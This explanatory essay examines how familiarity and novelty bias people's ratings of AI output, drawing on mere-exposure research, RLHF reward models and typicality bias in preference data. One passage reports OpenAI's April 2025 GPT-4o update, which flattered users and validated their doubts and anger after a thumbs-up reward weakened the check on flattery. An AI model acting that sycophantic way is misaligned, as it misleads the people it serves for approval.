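# Familiarity and novelty effects when people rate new kinds of AI output

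## What a human rating measures and how familiarity can enter it

A program can check a sum or a chess move, but there is usually no such check for an essay or a synthetic voice, so AI developers ask people to read or listen and record a judgement. They use these judgements to compare systems, to decide which version to release and often to train the next one.

A rating is a score that a person gives to one output on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. The score reflects the rater's reaction, which depends partly on what they have seen before, although people often treat an average of many ratings simply as a measurement. Psychologists have long known that repeated contact alone can change how much people like something, usually increasing it, and they call this the mere-exposure effect. So when an AI system produces something unlike anything its raters have seen, a low score may mean that the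 output is poor, or only that it is strange to them. High scores are ambiguous too, because novelty can please people for a while and then wear off.

Acclimatisation is the change in a person's ratings of an unchanged output as they get used to that kind of output. A real deficiency is a shortfall in the output that remains once raters are used to its kind and able to judge it. The two are hard to tell apart, and much of the difficulty comes from how people give scores.

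### Rating formats

The simplest rating format is a numbered scale. OpenAI had 15 trained raters score summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reproduces the instructions. For coherence, a 1 meant the summary was impossible to understand, a 4 meant mistakes or confusing phrasing made it a bit hard to follow, and a 7 meant it was perfectly clear. The scores in between had no description, so each rater had to decide what a 5 meant. Speech researchers call the average of many listeners' ratings, usually on a scale from 1 to 5, the mean opinion score (MOS).

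In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a public site, run by the French government, that collects such comparisons. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor can continue the conversation before voting. The site names the models only after the vote. It had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Arena, the best-known commercial site of this sort, reports more than 82 million votes, and its *FAQ* says that only votes cast while the models are anonymous affect its rankings. *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark built from real professional work, uses head-to-head comparison by human experts as its main measure. According to Epoch AI, a research group, a specialist in the field sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a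 model and one by a human professional, and ranks them.

Pairwise comparison avoids one problem with rating scales, because a harsh rater and a lenient one can both prefer A to B even if they would score them differently. But the comparison doesn't remove the effect of familiarity. If only one of the two outputs is of a kind the rater has never seen, its strangeness directly affects the choice, even when the makers' names are hidden.

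A rubric breaks the judgement into a list of criteria, each worth some number of points. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends that experts guide the list, that each item make sense on its own, that factual correctness outweigh style, and that negative items cover common mistakes. *ExecRubrics* (2026) defines the score as the sum of the points for the criteria the output meets, divided by the total of the positive points. With criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, an output that meets the first and last scores 7 out of 10. Rubrics leave less room for a vague feeling of strangeness to affect the rating, but familiarity can still influence which criteria are on the list. Someone who knows only the old kind of output may include no criterion for what the new kind does well.

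Ratings and pairwise comparisons become preference data when developers use them to train or rank models. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Developers therefore ask people to choose between pairs of answers and use the choices to train a second model, called a reward model. It gives each answer a number r and predicts that a rater will prefer A to B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). This probability is 50% when the two numbers are equal and about 73% when A's is higher by 1. The developers then adjust the original model so that it produces answers with higher numbers. The reward model is trained on the rater's choice without the reason for it. If raters pass over answers because they look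 odd, the reward model will score odd-looking answers lower, and later models will produce fewer of them. Typicality bias, a preference for the more usual of two equally good outputs, can enter a model this way.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model whose training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The updated model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. Those users were responding to agreeableness rather than strangeness, but their clicks entered training in the same way. Votes can also affect which models reach the public. LMArena, now called Arena, told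 its users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release.

### A gap of 0.7

Suppose raters score a new kind of output and a familiar kind on the same 5-point scale, and the new kind averages 3.1 while the familiar kind averages 3.8. Does the lower average mean the new kind is worse?

One can think of each score as a sum:

score = quality + familiarity + beliefs + context − severity + chance

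Quality is how good the output is at its task. Familiarity is the push, up or down, that comes from how well the rater knows outputs of that kind. Beliefs are the rater's ideas about who or what made it. Context is the effect of the other items in the test, because a decent summary looks better after several bad ones. Rater severity is how harshly this person scores compared with others judging the same items, and chance covers the rest, such as a lapse of attention. The sum is crude. A 5-point scale has a top and a bottom, and the parts can interact. It is still good enough to show how many different situations would produce the same 0.7:

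- The new kind really is worse.
- It is just as good, and raters marked it down because it was strange to them.
- Raters guessed that a machine had made the new outputs and a person the familiar ones, and they scored the guess.
- The new outputs happened to sit among unusually strong items.
- Different people scored the two kinds, and those who got the new kind were harsher.
- Raters could not judge the new kind and retreated to the middle of the scale. The middle of a 1-to-5 scale is 3, uncomfortably close to 3.1.
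- The 3.8 is too high. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that evaluators can take the polish of AI-written ideas for merit, because polished text is easy to process, and a familiar format may get the same unearned credit.
- Chance.

Several of these can be true at once, and they can shift the rating in opposite directions. A gap of 0.7 could mean that the new kind of output is worse by 0.2 and that its strangeness lowers the rating by another 0.5. It could also mean that the output is worse by a full point and that novelty raises the rating by 0.3. In the first case the developer should probably persevere, and in the second the product will look worse in a few months as the novelty fades.

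### Why more raters do not settle it

Recruiting more raters reduces the random error in an average score, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share. If chance moves a single score by about 1 point, it moves the average of 25 raters by about 0.2 and the average of 400 by 0.05. But if every rater takes off 0.4 because the output is strange, both averages are 0.4 too low, even though the error bars are narrower with 400 raters.

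Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, works this out for panels of judges in general. In the model, each judge sees true quality through a lasting bias, plus noise that is fresh at every judgement. Any bias common to all judges passes through the average untouched. The part that varies from judge to judge does shrink, but only as far as the judges differ. If the biases of any two panel members correlate at ρ, the variance of the panel's average bias is

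σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

where σ² is the variance of one judge's bias and k is the number of judges. As k grows the second term disappears and ρ stays. With ρ at 0.9, twelve judges remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, while their noise falls to 0.29 of one judge's. Raters who are all new to a kind of output come close to this case, since they all lack the same experience.

Agreement among raters doesn't show that they are measuring the right thing either, because a shared reaction also makes people agree. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) reports a related problem with nine language models that scored hateful comments. The models agreed well on the question about violence (0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the steps of the answer scale were out of order, so a higher answer did not reliably mean more of what was being measured.

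Differences between raters can be large, but they are easier to deal with because they show up in the data. Three annotators in *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) had mean ratings of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and they favoured different systems. The systems' scores seemed to differ highly significantly until the analysis accounted for these differences between annotators. The gaps between systems were then no larger than expected from the choice of annotators (p = 0.76). *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found that some crowd workers were so much stricter than others that real differences between dialogues barely showed. A modest shared signal appeared once the analysis adjusted for each worker's usual rating level.

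The standard tool for this is the many-facet Rasch model, which both Sachdeva and Boudol and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use. It treats the log-odds that a rater gives a score of k rather than k − 1 as θ − δ − α − τ, where θ is the quality of the output, δ the difficulty of the criterion, α the severity of the rater and τ the height of that step on the scale. In the OpenAI summaries, T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems. After Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish adjusted the ratings with a version of the Rasch model, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. The new ranking needs some caution because they fitted the Rasch model to each system separately and could not estimate a version with a separate term for the system, and they call the work a proof of concept.

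Even a perfect correction for severity would not solve the main problem in the example. The model identifies a harsh rater by comparing that rater with others. If everyone in the study finds the new kind of output strange, there is nobody to compare them with, and their shared reaction lowers the estimate of θ as if the output were of low quality.

### Three things called unfamiliarity

"Unfamiliar" can describe an item, a kind of item, or the limits of a rater's competence. These have different effects on a score.

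A rater may not have seen a particular item before. In *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, viewers gave an average liking rating of 3.4 to artworks they had seen in an earlier session and 3.2 to artworks they were seeing for the first time. In most tests of AI output, this kind of unfamiliarity hardly matters to the comparison because raters see every output once, so it affects the 3.1 and 3.8 ratings alike.

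Unfamiliarity with the kind, by contrast, affects only one side. Familiarity with a kind can carry over to items that are themselves new. Psychologists call one form of this the structural mere-exposure effect, which *Implicit structured sequence learning* describes as a tendency to prefer new stimuli that follow a familiar system of rules, whatever their surface features. *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction* gives some idea of the possible size. When people rated the same types of sentence repeatedly, their ratings rose early on by roughly 0.5 on a 7-point scale, then stayed flat, well short of the top. On a 5-point scale, that rise would be about a third of a point, or about half of the 0.7 gap. The figure can't be applied directly to AI output, and the rise may only show that people settled into a habit of giving each type the same number, not that the sentences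 struck them differently.

Some raters lack the skill to judge the output, and familiarity doesn't supply it. A mathematician who has never seen a proof written in code for a proof-checking program may find it ugly at first and stop minding after a few weeks. Someone with no mathematics can look at fifty of these proofs and grow comfortable with the format, but still not know whether the theorem is the one that anybody wanted. Missing skill weakens the effect of quality on the score, so good and bad examples get similar scores. It therefore can't be treated as another amount to add or subtract in the sum above. The art study, which compared untrained, trained and expert viewers, illustrates that exposure and skill can vary separately. Its hypothesis was that the effect of having seen a work before would depend on expertise, but it found no overall difference between the groups. Exploratory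 tests within each group found the effect only among the trained viewers, and only for portraits.

### Liking, usefulness and correctness

A single question such as "how good is this?" leaves raters to decide what they are rating. They may report how much they like the output, how useful they think it would be, or whether they believe it is correct. OpenAI's list of things to reward in training has separate entries for whether answers are correct, helpful, and liked by users.

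Exposure can affect liking, perceived usefulness and judged correctness differently. Liking does not always rise with familiarity. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, had people smell the same odours in several sessions. All the odours became more familiar, but only the neutral and mildly pleasant ones became more pleasant, while the pleasantness of the unpleasant and very pleasant ones did not change. Perceived usefulness can rise because people learn what a tool is good for and get more out of it, and it would be odd to call that a bias. Repeated exposure does not change whether an output is correct, but it may change a rater's opinion of its correctness, since people can mistake processing fluency, the ease with which they take something in, for truth.

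Some questions leave more room for such drift than others. For the OpenAI summaries, raters judging accuracy had to compare the summary with the article and give it no more than 5 out of 7 if it added anything. Raters agreed most on accuracy (0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement) and least on coherence (0.31), which is mostly about how easy the summary is to read. Both figures are low partly because so many scores were near the top of the scale.

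In the GPT-4o episode, liking also did not match the other qualities. Before the release, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it based on the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

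## How repeated exposure changes liking, for good work and bad

Most of what psychologists know about how familiarity affects ratings comes from experiments on things much simpler than AI output, such as made-up words, photographs of strangers, smells and paintings. These experiments have a large advantage over surveys of AI users because the experimenter decides how often each person encounters each item. Nobody controls how often survey respondents encounter a new chatbot or synthetic voice, so those who have encountered it most may be the ones who liked it to begin with.

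### Zajonc's experiments

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated contact with something is enough to improve a person's attitude to it, even if nothing pleasant or useful comes with the contact. Plenty of evidence already showed that people like what is common. Zajonc gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites, such as "able" and "unable", and asked which word had the more favourable meaning. In 126 of the pairs, most students chose the word that appears more often in print. High-school students' liking for seven vegetables followed American farm output almost perfectly, with corn and potatoes at the top of both lists. But liking may be the cause rather than the effect, since farmers may grow a lot of corn because people like it. The same doubt affects any comparison between a familiar kind of AI output and a strange one, since the familiar kind may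 have become common because it was good.

To find out which way the effect runs, Zajonc varied how often people were exposed to unfamiliar words. Seventy-two people, tested one at a time, practised pronouncing twelve made-up "foreign words". The experimenter showed each word on a card for about two seconds and said it aloud, and the participant repeated it. Each participant practised two of the words once, two twice, two five times, two ten times and two 25 times, and never saw the last two. Different participants got different words at each frequency, so that a pleasant-sounding word would not bias the result. Zajonc then told them that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess how good or bad each one's meaning was, on a scale from 0 to 6. All twelve words got a higher average rating from people who had seen them five or more times than from people who had seen them twice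 or less. If exposure made no difference, that would happen about once in 4,000 tries.

Practice at pronouncing the words might have explained this, so Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that people only looked at. Repeated exposure raised the ratings of eleven of the twelve characters. In a third version, people saw yearbook photographs of male students and said how much they might like each man. Repeated exposure raised the ratings of nine of the twelve photographs. Only this version asked about liking, since the first two asked people to guess a meaning.

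The average ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures. Going from one exposure to two therefore adds about as much as going from ten to twenty, so most of the change comes early. Zajonc used this to explain why Amster and Glasman (1966) found no change when they showed people ordinary English words up to ten extra times. A person may have encountered an ordinary word a thousand times before the experiment, so ten more exposures is an increase of only 1%. By the same reasoning, a rater's first hour with a strange new format could shift the scores more than another year of ordinary chatbot prose would.

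Zajonc argued that people's preference for looking at new things doesn't contradict these findings, because looking at something is different from liking it. Harrison (1967) had one group rate how much they liked made-up words, characters and faces, and measured how much another group explored the same items. The items the second group explored most tended to be the ones the first group liked least, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.69. If a new AI feature holds users' attention in its first weeks, that may be because they are still unsure how to respond to it.

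### The rise and fall of liking

Liking often stops rising after repeated exposure, whereas a logarithmic curve would keep rising. In a 1953 study that Zajonc cites, Alpert played people sounds with unfamiliar rhythms. The listeners found the sounds unpleasant at first, then liked them more, and grew indifferent after further repetitions. Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, so exposure accounted for roughly 7% (0.26 squared) of the variation in liking. The effect typically peaked within 10 to 20 presentations.

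Montoya and colleagues (2017) later fitted a curve to each set of results they could find. As Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, describe it, that meant 268 curves from 81 articles, and the overall pattern was an inverted U, in which liking rises, levels off and then falls. The fitted equation has the form

L(n) = a + bn − cn²

where L(n) is liking after n exposures, a is liking at the start, b is roughly what each exposure adds at first, and c sets how quickly that benefit wears out. The slope of the curve is b − 2cn. It is positive early on and reaches zero at n = b/2c, which is the peak. Putting that value of n back into the equation gives a total gain of b²/4c. Liking is back where it started at n = b/c, twice as far along.

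In an invented case with b = 0.10 and c = 0.005, liking peaks at 0.10/0.01 = 10 exposures, where the gain is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. Three-quarters of that gain (0.375) arrives by the fifth exposure. By the twentieth the gain is gone, and at the twenty-fifth liking is about 0.6 points below where it began.

Suppose the new kind of output from the earlier example, whose average rating starts at 3.1, follows this curve while the familiar kind stays at 3.8. The gap shrinks from 0.7 to 0.2 after ten exposures, then returns to 0.7 after twenty. A developer who collected ratings only at the start and after twenty exposures would conclude that familiarity had no effect.

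The two curves are also hard to tell apart early on, so a short rating session can't distinguish a format that people will come to like from one they will tire of. A logarithmic curve that gains 0.5 by the tenth exposure stays within about 0.05 of the inverted U up to that point. By the twenty-fifth exposure, the logarithmic curve shows a gain of nearly 0.7 and the inverted U a loss of about 0.6.

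Sguerra and colleagues at the music service Deezer looked for the inverted U outside the laboratory. They followed 125,000 users who each encountered at least one of 124 songs 40 times within two months. The songs came from seven albums released on the same day in November 2021. A user who listened for 30 seconds or more counted as interested. Interest rose over the first exposures and then declined, and the fitted curve peaked at 12 exposures. For classic rock albums, which most users probably knew already, interest only declined.

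The rise was tiny, however. Using the published coefficients, the fitted chance that a user listens for at least 30 seconds is about 79% at the second exposure, 79.5% at the twelfth and 75% at the fortieth. The sample also excludes everyone who tired of a song and dropped it before 40 exposures, so it consists largely of fans. The researchers note that the real curve isn't symmetrical, so a quadratic can't fit it exactly.

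The evidence on sound is mixed. In the analysis by Montoya and colleagues, liking for sounds fell on average before it rose. A review of music research by Chmiel and Schubert found that 50 of 57 studies fit an inverted U or a segment of one, a generous standard because a plain rise or a plain fall counts as a segment. For synthetic speech, Stephen Williams reported an inverted U in 1987, when the voices were very different from today's. Anyone collecting mean opinion scores for synthetic voices would be unwise to assume that liking for a new voice will peak at any particular number of exposures.

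### Why repetition changes liking

Zajonc proposed that repeated exposure increases liking by reducing an initial fear of new things. A young raven that meets a new object, such as a camera or an old bottle, flies to a high perch and stares at it for hours before coming closer. If people have a milder version of this reaction, each harmless exposure should weaken it and so improve their attitude toward the object. Zajonc tested this by measuring skin conductance, which rises with arousal, while people looked at made-up words. The response to a word shrank over the first seven or eight exposures and then levelled off. A word that first appeared on the 67th of the 86 trials still produced a strong response, so drowsiness alone doesn't explain the decline.

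Another explanation is processing fluency. People find things easier to see, read or pronounce when they have met them before, and they may mistake that ease for a quality of the thing itself. The same mistake seems to contribute to the illusory truth effect, in which people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have met it before. If fluency increases both liking and belief, a rater who has seen many outputs in one format may find the next one more pleasant and more believable without having checked it.

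The best evidence for the fluency account is that earlier exposure can increase liking even when people don't remember it. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc reported in 1980 that people preferred images they had seen before, even when they could not recognise them. Bornstein suggested in a review that recognition may even weaken the effect. The fluency account can explain this, because someone who remembers seeing a picture knows why it feels easy to take in and has less reason to attribute that feeling to the picture itself.

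What people do during exposure also affects how much their liking changes. *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* describes six experiments with letters, pronounceable non-words and abstract images. In all six, liking rose more when people mentally rehearsed the items than when they did not. The paper concludes that fluency and misattribution can't account for this, though one might object that rehearsal itself makes items fluent. Whichever explanation is right, people who read outputs attentively to score them may get used to them at a different rate from people who scroll past them.

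Daniel Berlyne proposed two simultaneous processes to explain why liking falls again, which neither wariness nor fluency explains. Through habituation, the discomfort of the new wears off, while tedium builds up with every repetition. Habituation has most of its effect early and tedium outweighs it later, so liking follows an inverted U. The classic rock albums fit this account well, since listeners who had got used to the songs years ago had only the tedium left. But a curve of the right shape doesn't prove that these two processes produced it. The analysis by Montoya and colleagues provides the best evidence for the curve, yet it also challenges Berlyne's theory and three others.

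The choice of theory affects what a developer should expect from a low first score. If wariness or lack of fluency caused it, a few harmless meetings should raise it. If tedium causes a later fall, the fall need not reveal anything about the output except that people have had enough of it. (How this plays out with AI systems that people use for weeks is a separate matter, because they also learn what the system can do.)

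### Where the effect weakens or disappears

The best-known experiments used items that people had no feelings about. The effect of repeated exposure is less dependable when people start out with an opinion. In the odour experiment by Delplanque and colleagues, 40 people rated pleasantness from 0 to 600, and ratings rose only for neutral and mildly pleasant smells. A felt-tip pen with no odour in it gained the most, 111 points. Strawberry, which people had liked best from the start, did not gain.

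Strawberry's rating was still about 95 points below the top of the scale, so the limit of the scale is probably not the only reason it didn't rise. Delplanque and colleagues suggest that people recognised the smell, which may weaken the effect of repeated exposure. About two-thirds of them could name strawberry without help. But only one in eight could name cheese, one of the unpleasant smells, and its rating didn't rise either, so recognition can't explain both results. Perhaps people have a reason to keep disliking something unpleasant, at least when it smells of something that could make them ill.

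Results for other disliked things vary. Delplanque and colleagues mention experiments in which people came to dislike caged snakes and angry faces less after repeated exposure, and another in which unpleasant words became more unpleasant. Raters are therefore more likely to get used to a new AI output that they find merely odd than to one that repels them. The research doesn't support a firm prediction about outputs that repel them.

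In most of these experiments people encountered the same item again, whereas raters of AI output usually encounter new items of the same kind. The closest evidence on that situation comes from linguistics. *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction* reports three experiments, two on English and one on German, in which each participant rated 372 different sentences of recurring types in six blocks. The rise of about half a point on the 7-point scale, mentioned earlier, came almost entirely after the first block of 62 sentences, so it took well under an hour.

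With repeated exposure, ratings rose mostly for sentences that started with middling scores. Ratings for sentences like "Most people like very much a cup of tea in the morning" rose by about 0.5 in one of the English experiments and 0.3 in the other. Ordinary sentences stayed near the top of the scale. Grammar didn't seem to matter much, because types with nothing in common except a middling first score all tended to rise. There were exceptions, including a middling German type whose ratings did not change.

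The higher ratings could simply reflect practice with the scale. The paper points out that practice wouldn't explain why the ratings rose rather than fell, but it had no comparison group that rated other sentences first. An earlier experiment by Zervakis and Mazuka, which the paper reviews, did. One group rated 500 experimental sentences in five blocks, while the other rated 400 unrelated sentences and then a single experimental block, so both groups had plenty of practice with the scale before the final block. In that block, the people who had already seen the same kinds of sentence rated most of the middling types higher. This is better evidence that people do acclimatise to a kind of sentence, although one middling type again failed to rise.

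Repeated exposure does not always raise ratings, however. The same paper surveys earlier work, including a long series of experiments by Sprouse in which repeated exposure raised the ratings of none of the sentence constructions tested. The other studies surveyed often differ on which constructions improve.

Some studies of art have also found no effect, and Bornstein's review had already found weaker effects for drawings and paintings than for other things. Smith (2025), in *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, showed people abstract paintings repeatedly. They did not come to like the paintings more, and after three repetitions they said the paintings moved them less. Smith argues that people look for meaning in a painting and that this probably outweighs any effect of fluency. Participants were more moved by paintings that reminded them of something in their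 own lives. In later experiments with AI-generated pictures, people at first seemed more likely to think a human had made a picture if they had seen it before, but this result did not hold up in a larger sample.

Much AI output is more like Smith's paintings than Zajonc's words, because people try to make sense of it. The large, regular effects in the early experiments may depend on the material having no meaning.

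### Cutting's Impressionists

If repetition can make people like a nonsense word, perhaps it can also make them like a bad essay or an ugly picture. Waiting to see whether ratings rise would then be a less reliable way to tell whether people disliked the work because it was unfamiliar or because it was bad. Two studies of paintings are relevant here, and their results seem to conflict.

Cutting (2003) investigated why some Impressionist paintings are famous and others by the same artists are not. Cutting took 66 paintings and pastels from the collection of Gustave Caillebotte, a rich painter who bought his friends' work, and paired each with a similar picture by the same artist. Cutting and an assistant then searched the books in Cornell University's libraries for the 132 pictures and found 4,232 appearances in 980 books. Cutting used the counts for each picture to estimate how often an ordinary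 person might have seen it.

In the first test, 166 Cornell students saw the pairs and chose the picture they liked better. They chose the more widely published one 59% of the time. The preference grew with the difference between the logarithms of the two counts (a correlation of 0.54), which fits Zajonc's curve. The students said they recognised only 2.7% of the pictures, and those who had never taken an art history course showed the same preference as those who had. A separate group of students rated how typical of Impressionism each picture was, and these ratings did not predict which pictures people preferred.

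Publishers may reproduce the better pictures more often, so a preference for those pictures could reflect their quality rather than exposure. To separate the two, Cutting tried to reverse the preference in a classroom. At the start of 21 lectures in a later year, students saw a dozen or so pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the term, the less published picture of each pair appeared four times and the more published one once. No picture appeared twice on the same day or on successive days. Earlier work had found that mixed sequences and longer delays strengthen the effect of exposure, so the effect may be weaker when raters see long batches of near-identical outputs.

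In the 22nd lecture, 116 students chose between the pictures in 51 pairs. They picked the more published one 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in the first test. Its share of the votes fell in 41 of 50 pairs, excluding one tie. A few seconds of unexplained exposure, spread over the term, had removed the more published pictures' advantage, which may have come from a century of appearing in art books.

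The comparison group was a different class from two years earlier, and students were not randomly assigned to see the pictures, so the two classes could have differed in other ways. Still, the change is large and consistent enough across pairs that exposure is the most likely explanation.

Cutting draws a stronger conclusion, that exposure explains the preferences and quality is unnecessary. Some colleagues had suggested that viewers can simply tell which picture is better, and Cutting's reply was "I don't believe this for a moment." One argument for this is that children aged six to nine chose the more published picture only 51% of the time. Since they had seen few Impressionist paintings, they had no familiarity to go on. But young children may also lack the skill to see what makes one Renoir better than another, and in that case they would choose at random with respect to quality too.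 (They seemed to like bright colours.)

Cutting also argues that if students had judged by quality alone, four showings in a lecture hall shouldn't have changed their minds. That is true, but it only shows that quality wasn't the sole influence. Exposure changed about nine in every hundred choices, which it could easily have done by swaying the close ones. Cutting's design has many close choices because each pair consists of two works by the same major artist, in a similar style and on a similar subject. Exposure might not so easily change a preference for a good painting over a dreadful one.

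### Kinkade, Millais and the paintings that grew on people

The philosophers Aaron Meskin, Mark Phelan, Margaret Moore and Matthew Kieran therefore ran a similar experiment with art they considered bad. They used paintings by Thomas Kinkade, whose work one reviewer called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics", and, for comparison, paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected nineteenth-century English artist. Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms* lists Kinkade's *A Peaceful Retreat* and Millais's *Blow, Blow Thou Winter Wind* among the pictures.

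The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* describes a study of more than 100 Leeds students. Midway through their classes, one group saw some paintings once and others four or five times, while a control group saw none. Later both groups saw all the paintings and rated how much they liked each one. The control group improves on Cutting's comparison with an earlier year.

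Meskin, Moore and colleagues report in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* that people liked Kinkade's paintings less after exposure, but that their liking for Millais's did not fall. The university's announcement, however, quotes Kieran as saying that people liked Millais's paintings more. If liking for Millais rose, the experiment reproduced the usual mere-exposure effect for good work and found the opposite for bad work. If it simply did not fall, the experiment found no mere-exposure effect, only a drop in liking for Kinkade.

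Either way, the result contradicts the idea that people will come to like whatever they see often enough. Meskin and colleagues also use it to propose a "rough and ready test" for bad art, based on the idea that repeated exposure makes people like bad art less and other art more. If the test worked for AI output, a developer could show raters a strange new format several times and learn from the change in their scores whether the format was any good.

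The experiment had over 100 viewers but only two painters, which is too few to support a claim about good and bad art in general, however many viewers took part. Kinkade and Millais differ in much besides merit, including their century and style, and any of those differences could have affected how quickly the students got tired of their paintings. The students all came from one university. They rated how much they liked the paintings rather than how good the paintings were, and these ratings can differ, since a person can be sick of a picture and still think it's good.

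The inverted U can also explain the result without assuming that viewers detect quality. Suppose that liking for the Millais paintings follows the invented curve from before, with b = 0.10 and c = 0.005, while the Kinkade paintings have b = 0.02 and c = 0.01. After five exposures, liking for Millais is up by 0.375 and liking for Kinkade is down by 0.15. The Kinkade curve peaks sooner, after a single exposure, and strong colours or an obvious subject might be enough to cause that.

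If people quickly tire of a painting, that is arguably part of what makes it bad, because a painting is meant to hang on a wall for years. This reasoning applies much less to a contract summary, which a client may read once and which is bad if it leaves out the termination clause.

A further difficulty comes from Meskin and colleagues' own account. While looking for more bad art for follow-up experiments, they considered paintings by Armen Eloyan, whose work critics had described in unflattering terms. After a while, they began to find some of the paintings smart, funny or quirky. They dropped the paintings from the experiment, reasoning that they should have started to like them less if they were really bad.

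They tell the story lightly, and it concerns the follow-up, not the original study, for which they chose painters by reputation. But it shows how the test can become circular. If researchers remove from the "bad" group every work that people come to like, they will find that people never come to like bad work. The Eloyan paintings could have been good all along, with the philosophers needing time to see it, or they could have been bad paintings that the philosophers came to like through exposure. To tell which, researchers would need a judgement of quality that doesn't depend on the change in liking. They would need the same for known-weak items in a test of AI output.

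Other findings don't fit the test either. Smith's abstract paintings moved people less after three repetitions, but it would be odd to conclude that the paintings were bad. The smell of cheese was unpleasant and stayed equally unpleasant with repetition, although according to the test, liking for it should have fallen.

The sentence experiments are more helpful here because grammar gives a standard of badness that doesn't depend on liking. *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction* included nonsense strings such as "The ink was for spilled." Each participant saw 42 of them, and the strings' ratings stayed at the bottom in all three experiments. This suggests that exposure doesn't make people who know the language rate nonsense more highly.

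Repeated exposure did raise ratings for sentences that were ungrammatical but understandable. Sentences like "Old man he work garden grow many flower and vegetable" started with ratings as low as those for nonsense, then gained between 0.25 and 0.40 points in the three experiments, though their ratings stayed low. The researchers suggest that people learned to tell these sentences apart from nonsense because their meaning can be worked out. They don't think people came to find the sentences more acceptable. If they are right, the later ratings were more accurate than the first ones.

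## The preference for typical text in data used to train AI models

Preference data lacks the main advantage of the exposure experiments because nobody controls or records what the raters had read beforehand. Researchers can still use a base model to test whether raters favour text that resembles most other text. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, with no training on human feedback. Because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, the probability it assigns to a response is a rough guide to how typical the response is.

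Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, used this measure to argue that typicality bias is widespread in preference data and makes AI models repeat themselves. They write the reward that raters' choices imply for a response y to a request x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how useful the response really is, π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the base model, α is the weight that raters give to typicality, and ε is noise. If α is positive, raters tend to choose the more probable of two equally useful responses.

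### What the raters chose

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues needed pairs of equally useful responses, which they took from *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset in which about 200 annotators in the United States rated responses separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Zhang and colleagues treated correctness as the measure of true usefulness and helpfulness as the reward. They found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same request with equal correctness ratings. They calculated each response's average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of a word) and estimated how well the difference between the two averages predicted which response got the higher helpfulness rating.

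The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a margin of 0.07. When one response was one standard deviation more typical than the other, raters scored it as more helpful about 59% of the time. A second analysis, which used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, gave estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

Most other preference datasets have no separate ratings for correctness, so Zhang and colleagues used a simpler test in the paper's appendix. They sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets and counted how often the preferred response was also the more probable one under each of five smaller base models. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where 50% would mean no relationship. The lowest rate is within sampling error of 50%, but most are well above that range.

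These tests are weaker evidence of a bias because they don't hold quality constant. If better responses are usually more probable, raters with no preference for typical text would still choose the more probable response more than 50% of the time. The preferences in UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, came from GPT-4 rather than people.

### Whether typicality was the reason

Even in the HelpSteer test, two equally correct answers can differ in quality, because one may be better organised or closer to what the person wanted. HelpSteer includes a separate rating for coherence, but the regression adjusts only for correctness. Clear writing may well be more predictable than muddled writing, since each sentence prepares the reader for the next. Raters who favour predictable text may therefore be rewarding clarity, as they should.

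Length could also contribute. Tokens generally become easier to predict as more text precedes them, so longer responses tend to have a higher average probability per token, and raters may find longer responses more helpful.

The correctness ratings are another weak point. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a later, similar dataset, agreement between annotators on correctness was initially only 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.79 after the organisers clarified the guidelines and removed responses on which annotators differed widely. If the original HelpSteer ratings were similarly noisy, many of the pairs rated equally correct were not, and the more probable response may more often have been the correct one.

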